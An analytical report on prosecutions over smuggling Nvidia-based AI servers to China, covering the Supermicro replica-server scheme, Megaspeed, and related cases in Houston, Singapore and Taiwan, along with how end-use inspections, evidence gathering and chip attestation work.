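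The messages fit well with events that agents witnessed. The names Yuan posted matched the six that the undercover agent received. The inspection document in the chat was identical to the one the inspectors carried on 27 May, and the three trucks promised on 23 May arrived on the morning of the 28th. The group's initial mistake about who had taken the goods also helps to date the conversations, because its members named the Department of Homeland Security at first and switched to the correct agency only after BIS sent its notice on 3 June. Yuan's lawyers would find it very difficult to argue that the chats are fake.

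Fox's description of Yuan's role is more open to challenge. He writes that Yuan "directed multiple aspects" of the scheme, but in the quoted messages Yuan mostly takes requests from the parent company's executives and from people connected to Fortune Global. Others wrote the plan for the inspection and circulated the false histories. Fox also quotes Yuan's voice message of 7 June in fragments joined by ellipses, and readers cannot tell whether these mark pauses or omissions. Prosecutors don't need to prove that Yuan was in charge to convict him of conspiracy, because a subordinate who knowingly joins the plan is also guilty. But a jury might more readily believe that a subordinate did not know the whole plan.

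### Intent and the change in policy

President Trump complicated the Houston trial by allowing Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to approved customers in China. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the Justice Department to hand over internal administration records about those dealings. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* quotes Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, who said the government was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls." Defence lawyers can use such confusion to argue that their client did not know he was breaking the law, or that the law hardly mattered.

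Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the department, suggested that prosecutors could call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that the president's comments had not changed the policy in force at the time. Hoyt later withdrew his demand in one paragraph at the end of a 15 June 2026 order that also delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

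The group chats probably rebut this defence better than a licensing officer would. They date from May and June 2025, months before FOX 13 reported the new policy, and show people worrying about the American export rules then in force. The new policy also required approval, which nobody in the Houston case had sought.

### How agents got the messages

Encryption protects a message on its way between phones, but not once an agent can read the recipient's phone or the recipient decides to share its contents.

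Neither Houston affidavit explains how agents obtained the chats, but O'Neill's contains a strong clue. The messages he quotes from the labelling chat begin at 1.13 a.m. on 2 April 2025, when Gong added the relabeller. Those he quotes from a second chat begin after the relabeller joined it at 3.48 p.m. on 16 May. New group members usually cannot see earlier messages, so this is what one would expect if agents had read both chats on the relabeller's phone, with his consent or a warrant.

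The second chat is important evidence against Gong, who was a member, because its title contains Fortune Global's name and the words "New York Equipment Label Changing Service". Agents already had freight papers connecting the SANDKYAN goods to Fortune Global, and the title connects Gong's labelling business to the same customer.

The source of Yuan's messages is less clear. The Asiacom employee could have supplied some of them, since he belonged to at least one of the chats and told agents who was behind a username in another. But Fox also quotes a chat among Yuan and two executives of the parent company, and does not list the employee as a member. Those messages probably came from Yuan's phone, his account or a company computer. Agents must have had them before Yuan's arrest, because Fox swore the affidavit the same day. The last message Fox quotes is from 14 June, so agents may have copied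 a device at any point in the following five months.

Some of the messages in the Georgia case came from the border search of Matthew Kelly's phone, and those in the El Monte case came from phones that agents seized.

### The excluded evidence

EconoTimes did not explain what key evidence the judge excluded in the unnamed case, or why, so it is impossible to say how much of that prosecution survived. Hoyt's reported orders in Houston concern records that the defence wanted from the government, not the exclusion of evidence. The EarthMade case is unlikely to be the unnamed one because agents had arrested Greg Lui only two months earlier.

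If agents obtain evidence through an illegal search, a judge can exclude it and anything the search led to, unless the government can show an independent source. A defendant can generally make this objection only if agents violated his own rights. Gong, for example, could not normally object to a search of the relabeller's phone, nor could Yuan object if an employee handed over a chat that the employee was part of. Evidence from insiders is therefore safer for prosecutors than evidence from a defendant's own phone, which agents usually need a warrant to search.

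The search of Kelly's phone is easier to challenge in court. Border officers can search a traveller's phone without a warrant, but federal appeals courts disagree about how extensive these searches can be and what officers may look for. Since BIS already knew about the alleged Georgia scheme, Kelly's lawyers could argue that agents used a border inspection to avoid getting a warrant in an ordinary criminal investigation. The government could answer that border officers are supposed to look for illegal exports.

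A judge may also exclude evidence for reasons unrelated to a search. A message from someone who is not in court is often hearsay, which juries normally may not use as proof that what it says is true. Statements that conspirators make to advance their plan are an exception, but prosecutors have to persuade the judge that the writer was a conspirator. That could be difficult in Houston, where agents had not identified "4.32" or several members of Yuan's chats. The exception also might not cover the discussions of a cover story, because covering up a finished crime does not always count as advancing it. Prosecutors would probably win that point, since the group was still trying to get the chips back.

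Without the messages, the cases against some defendants would weaken more than others. In Georgia, prosecutors would still have two certificates English signed, his emails to the server maker and a payment of more than $20 million. The case against Kelly seems to depend more on his phone. In Houston, agents would still have the chips, the false labels and the $1 million payment, and the Asiacom employee could testify about the boxes in the office. But they would have much less evidence of what Yuan thought was happening when he sent six men to New Jersey.

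## Checks on servers after delivery abroad

American agents can open a suspicious crate in New Jersey, but they need permission to inspect it once it reaches a warehouse in Southeast Asia. They inspect goods abroad through end-use checks, visits to confirm that controlled goods are with the declared user. Officials call a check made after delivery a post-shipment verification. The Supermicro case is useful for studying these visits because prosecutors have described in detail how the alleged smugglers prepared for them.

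### Who makes the checks

BIS posts export control officers at a few American embassies and consulates, and each officer covers a group of countries. It also sends agents from the United States on short inspection trips, and commercial staff at embassies do some checks for it. They may visit a buyer before BIS decides on a licence to see whether the company exists and has a use for the goods, or after shipment to see whether the goods arrived.

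To check a server, an officer would typically take the invoice and packing list to the declared address, ask who uses the machine and for what, and compare the serial number on its label with the seller's list. If the officer cannot establish that the buyer is genuine, BIS can add the company to its Unverified List. American firms can still sell to a listed company, but they cannot use licence exceptions and often need a signed statement from the buyer first.

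BIS reported about 1,500 checks in its 2023 fiscal year, when it had around ten export control officers abroad, though both numbers may have changed since. One officer, in Singapore, covered most of Southeast Asia. The count of checks includes every kind of product BIS controls, from aircraft parts to machine tools, so it gives little idea of how many AI servers BIS inspected.

An export control officer has no power to search a building in another country, so the host government has to allow the visit. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the checks and sends its own officials along. In October 2022, BIS announced that if a government held up a check for 60 days, BIS would start moving the company onto the Unverified List. After another 60 days, the company could go on the Entity List, which would cut it off from most American technology. The policy gives foreign governments a reason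 to cooperate.

Even where the government is friendly, the company usually learns of a visit beforehand, because somebody has to unlock the building and find the servers. That notice gives the company time to look up its records or, if it is dishonest, to stock a warehouse for the visit.

BIS also had less control over these buyers because exports to most of Southeast Asia needed no licence when the alleged schemes were running. When BIS issues a licence, it can inspect the buyer first and make access after delivery a condition of the sale. It could not do this for the company at the centre of the Supermicro case, but the licence requirement it announced for five countries in November 2026 should let it do so for more buyers.

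### Supermicro's customer

Prosecutors call this customer Company-1 and say only that it is based in Southeast Asia. According to the Department of Justice, Wally Liaw and Steven Chang directed Company-1's executives to order servers from Supermicro. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

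Company-1 was Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer in the 2024 fiscal year, when it bought $99.7 million of goods, according to Fortune (2026). The fiscal year ends in June, so nearly all of the $2.5 billion in alleged purchases must have come in the following eighteen months.

The $510 million in servers that prosecutors say reached China left in about three weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025. That is around seven times Company-1's average rate of buying over the two years. The likely reason for the hurry is that the US government had announced rules in January 2025, due to start on 13 May, that would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world. Liaw texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The government dropped the rules just before they were due to start.

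The text is weaker evidence than it looks, because an honest salesman would also have wanted to deliver before a new licence requirement. But it does explain why so many servers moved at once. A later inspection could have done little about them, since the first check prosecutors describe in any detail took place in August, about three months after those servers had gone.

### Holds and false leases

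Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the March 2026 indictment, says Supermicro's compliance team noticed the orders increasing, placed holds on shipments and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development, so the compliance staff were questioning a sale that one of the company's most senior people wanted.

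Chang also allegedly helped produce false lease agreements meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The compliance team had apparently asked about this, which was a good question because the servers need so much power. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2,000 such servers need around 20 megawatts before cooling. Few buildings have that much power available, and a utility or landlord could confirm whether Company-1 did. The published accounts do not show whether anyone at Supermicro contacted the landlords named in the leases.

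Supermicro's independent directors later investigated with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. Fortune (2026) reported in August that they found no evidence that management knew about the alleged smuggling, or that the company had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals. The second finding contradicts none of the prosecutors' allegations, because the direct customer was Company-1, which nobody claims was on a banned list. The directors reviewed only the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers who had bought restricted products.

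### The August 2025 audit

In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors say that these were "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas, and that the real ones had already gone to China. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of replicas at the places where Company-1 claimed to keep its purchases.

The replicas would have cost very little compared with the goods. If each had cost $1,000 to make, all 2,107 would have cost $2.1 million, less than the price of eight real servers in the EarthMade case.

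One of the auditors may not even have been in the warehouse. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that Willy Sun, the broker who has since pleaded guilty, took photos and videos of the staged servers for an auditor. According to the indictment, the auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1. EconoTimes reports instead that an auditor was away and lodging with a buyer, but KEYT's version is probably more accurate because it quotes the indictment directly. Chang had allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

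KEYT does not date this episode, but EconoTimes describes it together with the August count, so the two probably belong to the same audit. If so, some or all of the 2,107 servers may have been counted from pictures taken by one of the alleged smugglers, who could have chosen angles that made replicas look real.

The audit found 2,107 servers. At about $280,000 each, roughly the price in the Georgia and EarthMade cases, $2.5 billion would buy around 9,000. Some of Company-1's servers had newer B200 chips and probably cost more, but even at twice the price there would be more than 4,000. The rest could have been at other sites or not yet delivered, and the audit may have covered only certain orders. An auditor with a list of every server sold to Company-1 could have asked where the others were.

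### The Commerce Department's inspection

Four months later, the Commerce Department arranged to inspect Company-1's purchases. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker reused some of the replicas from August to prepare for the inspection. They unboxed the replicas, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, attached stickers to the replicas and their boxes, and repacked everything in Supermicro packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them on 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection.

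Sun also allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented Company-1. If he did this in person, the official who questioned him may be able to identify him as the man in the recording.

Prosecutors have not said what the inspector concluded. The Department of Justice describes the replicas as part of "an attempt to pass" the inspection, which leaves open whether the attempt worked. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, went further in a letter to stakeholders, writing that the schemes "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team" (Supermicro, 2026). The company has an obvious interest in this version, because its own auditors look less careless if the replicas also deceived a government inspector. Liang may also have meant other deceptions, such as false paperwork.

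The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* treats the case as evidence of a control system "that was never built to stop one" of these schemes. That criticism is fair for the company's audit, which allegedly accepted the replicas, but premature for the government's inspection, because an inspector shown only replicas could still have recognised them as fakes.

The inspection probably did not expose the scheme. Blanche's remark about the length of the investigation puts its start only slightly before the recording. The indictment is better evidence, because a grand jury returned it on 17 March 2026, 89 days after the recording. By then, prosecutors had traced two years of purchases, obtained encrypted messages among the defendants, and worked out how much hardware had gone to China during three weeks of the previous spring. Agents could hardly have done all this in three months if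 they had known nothing before the inspection.

The inspection may therefore have been a result of the investigation, since BIS chose, from many buyers in Southeast Asia, one whose supplier had already put holds on its orders. It may also have been a routine check on a very large customer. Agents who already suspected the replicas would still have had a good reason to hold the inspection, much as agents in Secaucus let the owners believe a thief had their GPUs. There is no public record that they did this.

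The inspection gave prosecutors evidence they would otherwise not have had, because someone who believed that Company-1 was keeping its servers would have no reason to stick serial numbers on fake ones. The staging also supports the charge of conspiring to defraud the United States, which includes using deceit to obstruct a government agency's work, even if the agency loses no money. Freifeld reported that Sun admitted this charge, among others, so he would find it hard to dispute the staging now.

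### Where the footage came from

The Department of Justice published stills from the surveillance footage, with Sun and the other broker circled, but did not explain how it got the footage. Company-1 rented the warehouse, so the cameras may have belonged to the landlord, a security firm or Company-1. Local police or American investigators could also have arranged the recording because they expected something to happen before the inspection.

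The indictment describing the hair dryer was two days old when agents arrested Sun on 19 March 2026, so the footage cannot have come from anything they seized during the arrest. Agents therefore obtained the recording, or at least a reliable account of it, in less than three months.

That is fast for evidence from abroad. When American prosecutors need a foreign company's records, they often send a formal request through the Department of Justice's Office of International Affairs, and the answer can take a year or more. The department thanked that office in its March announcement, but the office also handles extraditions, and one defendant, Chang, was a fugitive, so the thanks may have been unrelated to the recording. Prosecutors could have obtained the recording quickly if a landlord handed it over voluntarily or a foreign police force was already working on the case.

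If a landlord came forward with the recording afterwards, the replicas might have passed the inspection, and BIS might have seen nothing wrong for days or weeks. If investigators were watching on 18 December, they would not have believed the next day's display. Prosecutors will probably have to explain the recording's source if Liaw goes to trial, since they normally have to show that a recording is authentic before a jury can see it.

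### Megaspeed

The superseding indictment of December 2026 describes a second way of evading Supermicro's compliance team. Shuwei Shao allegedly paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China. AFP reports that one of Shao's own companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Megaspeed has said that its business is lawful and that it is investigating internally.

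Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted article that draws on the Associated Press and the Department of Justice, gives the fullest chronology. Supermicro placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Supermicro's checks. Shao wanted over 1,000 servers, and prosecutors say Liaw got around the hold by asking Sun to place the order through a Japanese firm, while texting that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

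If prosecutors describe the text accurately, it is among the most damaging evidence against Liaw, because it is hard to find an innocent reason for ordering in a Japanese company's name when he knew the actual buyer had failed a compliance review. The text alone would not prove he knew the servers were going to China, since Megaspeed was in Singapore.

*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) says that the new indictment appears to connect the earlier charges to Megaspeed. The chronology suggests, however, that Megaspeed is not Company-1. Company-1 was buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in April and May 2025, when Supermicro had a hold on Megaspeed, and Supermicro was still auditing Company-1 that August. Also, if Megaspeed had been one of the largest customers, Sun would have had no reason to tell Liaw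 that it was not a customer. The figures of $2.5 billion and $510 million therefore probably do not measure Megaspeed's purchases.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025, about four months after Supermicro's hold. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about the decision before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to Fortune's headline on his testimony, Nvidia made the decision because Megaspeed would not open some boxes.

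A refusal like that is useful information, and an inspector can get it with almost no effort. Megaspeed depended on Nvidia hardware, so it had a strong reason to satisfy Nvidia if it could. But the refusal does not prove that the boxes were empty or held replicas, since a company might keep new hardware sealed because it belongs to a customer or because opening it would complicate a resale. The published accounts also omit where the boxes were and who asked to look inside. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted its chips, which is consistent with Nvidia cutting off a customer over an unconfirmed suspicion.

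Jensen Huang is not a neutral witness on Megaspeed because he has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who led the company until 2025. He testified that the affair continued after Nvidia stopped the sales. The indictment does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing, and Blanche has said that the Department of Justice has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. Investigators should at least be able to check Nvidia's records for when and why it decided to stop the sales.

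The alleged business between Liaw and Shao continued after the listing. In July 2025, Liaw texted Shao to ask whether he could "quickly order 256 servers". A no-sell list stops orders in Megaspeed's name, but the alleged scheme had already moved to other names. Huang similarly testified that diversion probably happened through his "customer's customer's customer". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he also told the committee's chairman he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

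Nobody has said publicly whether Supermicro told BIS about its hold in February or Nvidia told BIS about the boxes in June. Either report would have reached the government before December 2025 and could have started the investigation. Supermicro is less likely than Nvidia to have reported promptly, because Liaw could still interfere with the compliance team's work.

### The missing customer in Singapore

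The check in the El Monte case was much simpler. A US officer in Singapore reportedly looked for the customer named on ALX Solutions' $28 million invoice and could not find it. The Department of Justice's summary of the affidavit doesn't mention this check, so the account here comes from press reports such as The Sun's.

A visit to an address takes an hour or two and needs no technical knowledge. It is a good way to detect a company that exists only on paper, like the supposed Colorado exporter in the Houston case.

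The same visit would not have exposed Company-1, which had executives, a warehouse and boxes with Supermicro's name on them. The alleged smugglers in that case were moving far more hardware and could afford a warehouse full of replicas. Address checks therefore tend to catch schemes that are less careful or too small to pay for one.

If the customer in Singapore did not exist, ALX's paperwork was false, but the GPUs could have gone to a different buyer in Singapore or to any other country. Investigators needed the payments from China and the messages on the seized phones to show where the GPUs were going.

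It is hard to judge how much the visit achieved without knowing its date. If the officer went in early 2024, the visit gave the government a strong warning about ALX while most of the shipments were probably still to come, and it could have triggered the investigation. If the officer went in 2025, agents may already have been building a case and used the visit to prove that there was no genuine customer.

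### Counting, reading labels and switching servers on

The replicas in the Supermicro case got past a count, which is the weakest way to check on a delivery. A count shows only how many objects that look like servers were in one place on one day, not what is inside them. It can also include the same objects twice if their owner moves them between warehouses before the next visit. The alleged smugglers did something similar when they used the same replicas for Supermicro's check in August and the Commerce Department's in December.

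Serial numbers are better because each should belong to one machine. An inspector who compares them with the seller's records can detect duplicates, older servers brought in from elsewhere, and boxes already counted at another site. But a matching serial number doesn't prove that the real server is there, because someone can peel the sticker off before the server leaves for China, or print a copy, and put it on a replica.

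The brokers' use of a hair dryer to change serial numbers suggests that they expected the inspector to read the numbers rather than just count the servers. They apparently did not expect anyone to plug the servers in.

A real server also stores its identity electronically. When it is running, an inspector can read the serial numbers of the machine and its GPUs from its management software and compare them with the manufacturer's records. A skilled person might alter some of these numbers, but H100 and later chips also contain a secret key that Nvidia installs during manufacture. The inspector can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key, and then check the signature against Nvidia's certificate. A replica, or a different chip with the original's sticker on it, cannot produce a matching signature.

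If the server in the warehouse has an internet connection, it could still pass the check by forwarding the random number to a genuine chip in Shenzhen and sending back the answer. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the network or by connecting a laptop directly to the machine.

An inspector can check for replicas without testing all 2,107 servers. If every server is a replica, the first test will reveal it. If one in ten is a replica, the chance of missing all of them in *n* random tests is about 0.9ⁿ, which is just under 5 per cent for 29 tests. The inspector has to pick the servers, because an owner who picked them could offer only genuine ones.

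Servers can be hard to test where they are stored. One with eight H100s needs several high-capacity power connections, which an ordinary warehouse may not have, and an owner could reasonably object to a stranger running expensive new equipment without proper cooling. An inspector could test a few randomly chosen machines at a nearby data centre, or at least open the cases and look for the GPUs. Prosecutors have not said how detailed the replicas were inside, so opening them might have been enough to expose them in August.

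Where servers are kept can be a clue before anyone examines them. AI hardware loses value quickly as newer chips come out, so a company that has paid hundreds of millions of dollars for it normally wants to start using it. A buyer might store servers for a few weeks while builders finish a data centre, but in December 2025, seven months after the spring rush of deliveries, Company-1 was showing an inspector servers in boxes.

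Even when inspectors find a working server, they learn only where it is that day. The owner could send it to China the following week, so a single visit is poor protection for hardware that stays useful for years. A remote test could be repeated more often. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and have to make the trip in both directions, so a chip that responds to a computer in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The test would not give an exact address, and a slow response might only mean a bad connection, but an export control officer could use the result to decide which warehouse to visit first.

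## Investigations in Singapore and Taiwan, and by journalists

Police in Singapore and Taiwan can search a warehouse under their own law, seize computers and account books, and hold the owner for questioning, all without the permission that American inspectors need. Both governments have used these powers in cases about AI servers, but they charged the suspects with lying and forging documents rather than breaking American export rules.

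### The Singapore fraud case

In late February 2025, police and customs officers in Singapore raided 22 places and arrested nine people. On 27 February, prosecutors charged two Singaporeans, Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Alan Wei Zhaolun, and a Chinese citizen, Li Ming, with fraud by false representation. Woon and Wei allegedly conspired in 2024 to tell a server supplier that the equipment would go only to the authorised end users. Li allegedly told a supplier in 2023 that the end user would be a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

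K. Shanmugam, then minister for law and home affairs, told reporters on 3 March that the investigation began with an anonymous tip. Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that the government did not know whether they had stayed in Malaysia.

Singapore asked the American authorities whether the servers contained items under US export control. Prosecutors had therefore charged three people before the government was sure that the hardware was restricted. They could do this because the alleged crime was lying to the supplier, and that charge did not depend on what the servers contained.

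Singapore has its own list of strategic goods, based on multilateral agreements, and it enforces United Nations sanctions. Its ministers have said that it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls but will not tolerate companies using deception to get around them. Fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the American export law. With a fraud charge, prosecutors don't have to trace the servers beyond Malaysia, but they still have to show that the men knew their statements were false.

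The fraud charge makes the suppliers important witnesses. If someone at Dell or Supermicro suspected the truth and approved the sale anyway, the defence could argue that the supplier was not deceived.

Prosecutors have valued the transactions at about $390 million. In June 2025 the court adjourned the case until 22 August, while prosecutors waited for replies from abroad. The case's later status is not confirmed.

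### The order for 130 servers

Much more is public about the case in Taiwan. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people over an order for 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Eight are charged with breach of trust and forgery, while the ninth is accused only of helping to siphon money from a distributor (Stan, 2026, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*).

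*搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, by 王 (2026), a reporter for Taiwan's Central News Agency, gives the fullest account of the indictment. Buyers of these servers had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers and could not resell them. Orders for eight or more also required a visit to the site where the servers would run. Flying Tiger Technology allegedly took control of a Japanese firm in February 2025 to use as a transit point for the servers, got onto Nvidia's list, and began planning the exports that July.

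The servers were supposedly going to a data centre run by Chief Telecom, but prosecutors say the defendants knew that its machine room had too little power and bandwidth for 130 of them. A B300 server with eight GPUs can draw about 14 kilowatts, so the order needed roughly 1.8 megawatts, not counting cooling. A visitor could have discovered the power shortage in a few minutes by asking how much power was available.

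An Nvidia manager surnamed Chang (not Steven Chang, the Supermicro manager charged in New York) was responsible for the check. He allegedly emailed his superiors to say that he had completed it and asked them to approve the order. Prosecutors also accuse him of hiding that Flying Tiger was short of money and that a Chinese company was paying. In the Houston case, Lenovo could not see who was funding Hsu, but here an employee of the seller's chip supplier allegedly knew who was paying.

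Flying Tiger received the servers in three batches, and 74 of them reached China. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press report, 50 of those went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went to Japan and then Hong Kong. The last 56 stayed in Taiwan.

During the second delivery, a Supermicro sales manager surnamed Wang allegedly hinted to a colleague, Lin, that he knew Lin's servers were going to China. Lin allegedly offered Wang a share of the profits to keep quiet.

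Prosecutors put the illegal gain at $21.2 million, or about $287,000 for each of the 74 servers. That is suspiciously close to the roughly $312,500 at which prosecutors valued each server in May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. Either the sellers nearly doubled their money, or the figure is closer to their total revenue than to their profit.

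### How Taiwan found the scheme

The first lead most likely came from customs officers. *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026), citing foreign media, reports that they stopped the final 56 servers after noticing something irregular. The exporter had declared Japan as the shipment's destination. But neither Stan nor 何 dates the interception, and customs could have acted on a request from investigators who already knew about the scheme.

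The public part of the investigation began on 20 May 2026, when a Coast Guard unit working for the Keelung prosecutors searched 12 places in several cities. Its officers went to the homes and offices of three businessmen, so they must have identified the men beforehand. They could have done so from an export declaration, which names the exporter.

The prosecutors' announcement that week also suggests that they started from shipping papers. They described more than ten servers that had gone to Hong Kong by sea through a third location, under a false description and with a destination in "Northeast Asia". This sounds like the Japanese route, which carried only eight servers according to the final indictment. They did not mention Indonesia, the route for 50 servers. An informant inside Supermicro would probably have known about the whole order of 130, although prosecutors may have withheld the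 rest.

Some evidence also suggests that Supermicro was in contact with Taiwanese investigators before their first searches. In an open letter on 1 July, the company said it had been cooperating with the Taiwanese authorities for several months, according to The Next Web's *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe* (2026). The first searches had taken place only six weeks earlier. Even if the letter is accurate, Supermicro may have been answering investigators' questions rather than reporting a crime.

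Supermicro later said that its cooperation led to the arrests of two former employees, but that doesn't settle the question. Those arrests came in a second round of searches on 29 June. *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026) reports that prosecutors launched that round after analysing their evidence. Supermicro could have helped them identify its employees even if customs had found the servers.

An American request is the least supported of the possible triggers for the Taiwanese investigation. No published account mentions one, and 何 describes the investigation as independent. It did follow the March charges against Liaw and the others in New York, which may well have made Taiwanese officials look harder at Supermicro servers leaving the island.

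### Three rounds of searches

In May, investigators seized 50 servers, phones, computers, account books, luxury cars and about NT$9 million in cash. Accounts differ on where they found the servers. The Next Web describes an interception at the port, while Lin, Yang and Chung report in *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case* that the servers were found in searches of the suspects' homes, warehouses and workplaces. A Coast Guard photograph from that day shows servers in a Keelung warehouse, which supports the second account. It is also unclear how these 50 servers relate to the 56 in the indictment. They may be mostly the same machines, with six more found elsewhere.

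A court let prosecutors hold the three businessmen without outside contact because the men might destroy evidence or coordinate their stories with witnesses. In Houston, by comparison, the suspects were still free to warn each other to delete their messages.

The June searches covered another 12 places, including Supermicro's regional headquarters, Chief Telecom and the distributor Albatron. Chief Telecom said that a company renting out data centre space has no right to interfere with its customers' equipment. That may be true of installed equipment, but it does not explain what anyone told Nvidia about the room's power supply.

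On 24 July, investigators searched the Nvidia manager's office and home, according to TechNews' *內鬼抓到了！涉嫌走私輝達高階 AI 晶片至中國，輝達經理羈押禁見* (2026). By then seven suspects were in detention. In two months, investigators had moved their searches up the supply chain from the resellers to the server company and its distributor, and then to Nvidia. The seized phones and account books probably helped, although prosecutors have not said which item led to which suspect.

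The indictment came 96 days after the first search. 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026) reports that the head of one company was still wanted. Two defendants confessed and cooperated, and prosecutors asked the court to treat them leniently. Both are accused of taking money from Albatron, so they may know more about the distributor's accounts than about the route to China.

Taiwanese prosecutors had a narrower law to work with than American prosecutors. Sending chips on to China is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, according to *Super Micro Insists Cooperation as Taiwan Authorities Storm Offices* (Zafar, 2026). The charges therefore concern the forged papers and the employees' betrayal of their companies. Prosecutors want four defendants, including the Nvidia manager, to receive the maximum sentence, which is only five years.

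This could leave a gap for a more careful smuggler. A trader who bought servers second-hand, promised nobody that they would stay in Taiwan and declared China as the destination might not have forged any documents or betrayed an employer. American law could still apply to him, because its export controls cover the chips even when they are abroad, but the United States would have to take him into custody before it could try him.

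### What local investigators can reach

Foreign customs records can fill a large gap in the American ones. When a server leaves Los Angeles for Singapore and continues to Malaysia, the AES shows only what the exporter declared in Los Angeles. Singapore's customs service has the declaration for the next leg, which may name a different exporter, buyer and product. Investigators who have both declarations can check, for example, whether 27 crates of servers arrived and 27 crates of "computer parts" left a week later.

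Local bank records also help, and Taiwanese prosecutors can request them directly. American agents could see Chinese money reaching ALX in California because it went into an American account. But if a Chinese buyer pays a trading company in Taipei, and that company pays a Taiwanese distributor, the money may never pass through an account that American prosecutors can easily subpoena.

They can also question the people who handled the goods, such as a landlord, a truck driver or the technician who knows how much power a machine room has. An American agent can request an interview abroad but usually cannot compel one.

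Investigators can use these powers only within their own jurisdiction. Singapore's police cannot search a Malaysian data centre, and Keelung's prosecutors cannot question the customers in China who received the 74 servers. Local officials may also need American help to identify what they have seized, as Singapore did. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Lin and colleagues, argues that allies need to align both their policies and their legal authorities with those of the United States. Taiwan shows why policy alone is not enough, since its prosecutors were willing to act but had to base the case on forgery and breach of trust.

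### What journalists found

Reporters began describing the trade well before prosecutors charged anyone. In June 2023, Reuters found vendors in Shenzhen's electronics markets offering A100s for about $20,000 each, roughly double the usual price. In August 2024, the New York Times described a businessman who said he had sent servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed reporters a message arranging a $103 million delivery, which works out to around $50,000 per chip, more than twice what Hsu paid Lenovo a few months later.

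These interviews are good evidence that restricted chips were reaching China, but they are much less useful for opening a criminal case, because the sellers spoke anonymously and were outside the reach of American police. Agents would need a lead they could trace back to the United States, such as a serial number in a photograph or the name of the company that first exported the server.

In October 2025, the New York Times reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had split from the Chinese gaming business 7Road in 2023 and had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Two months later, Bloomberg used trade records to estimate that Megaspeed's imports were worth at least $4.6 billion. Some customs authorities release shipment records that commercial firms collect and sell, so a reporter can add up a company's purchases without a subpoena. Reporters can also check company registers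 to see who owns and runs a company, and visit its address to see whether it has a data centre.

Ownership matters because American rules require a licence for advanced chips going to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a data centre in Malaysia. If Megaspeed were really run from China, its purchases could have been illegal without any servers entering the country. A company register is only weak evidence of this, since the listed director may not be the person making the decisions. Trade records show that hardware arrived at a declared destination, but not whether it stayed there.

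The Commerce Department was already investigating Megaspeed when the Times wrote about the company, according to the newspaper, so the articles did not open the American investigation. Singapore's police told the Times that they were investigating too. Supermicro had put its hold on Megaspeed eight months before the article, and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company four months before. Reporters may have learned about Megaspeed partly because officials were asking questions. The coverage could still have helped by bringing witnesses forward or pressing the government to act, since the charges against Shao did not become public until December 2026.

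No court document or official statement in the American, Singaporean or Taiwanese cases is known to credit a journalist with the first lead. This is fairly weak evidence that journalists did not provide one, because an affidavit does not have to explain how a case began.

Much of the detailed reporting on these cases came after the charges and started from the court papers. The Wire China notes that the Houston announcement got little attention at first because President Trump said the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Its reporters later identified Lenovo as the supplier the government had not named, so outsiders could ask the company how Hsu had passed its checks.

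## Which methods opened cases and which supplied proof

Across the six American cases and the two in Singapore and Taiwan, only two have a recorded reason for the investigation starting, and in both it was an anonymous tip. Investigators used most of their methods after they already had a suspect. Journalists also identified Lenovo only after prosecutors had announced the Houston case. The proof came mainly from business records and private messages.

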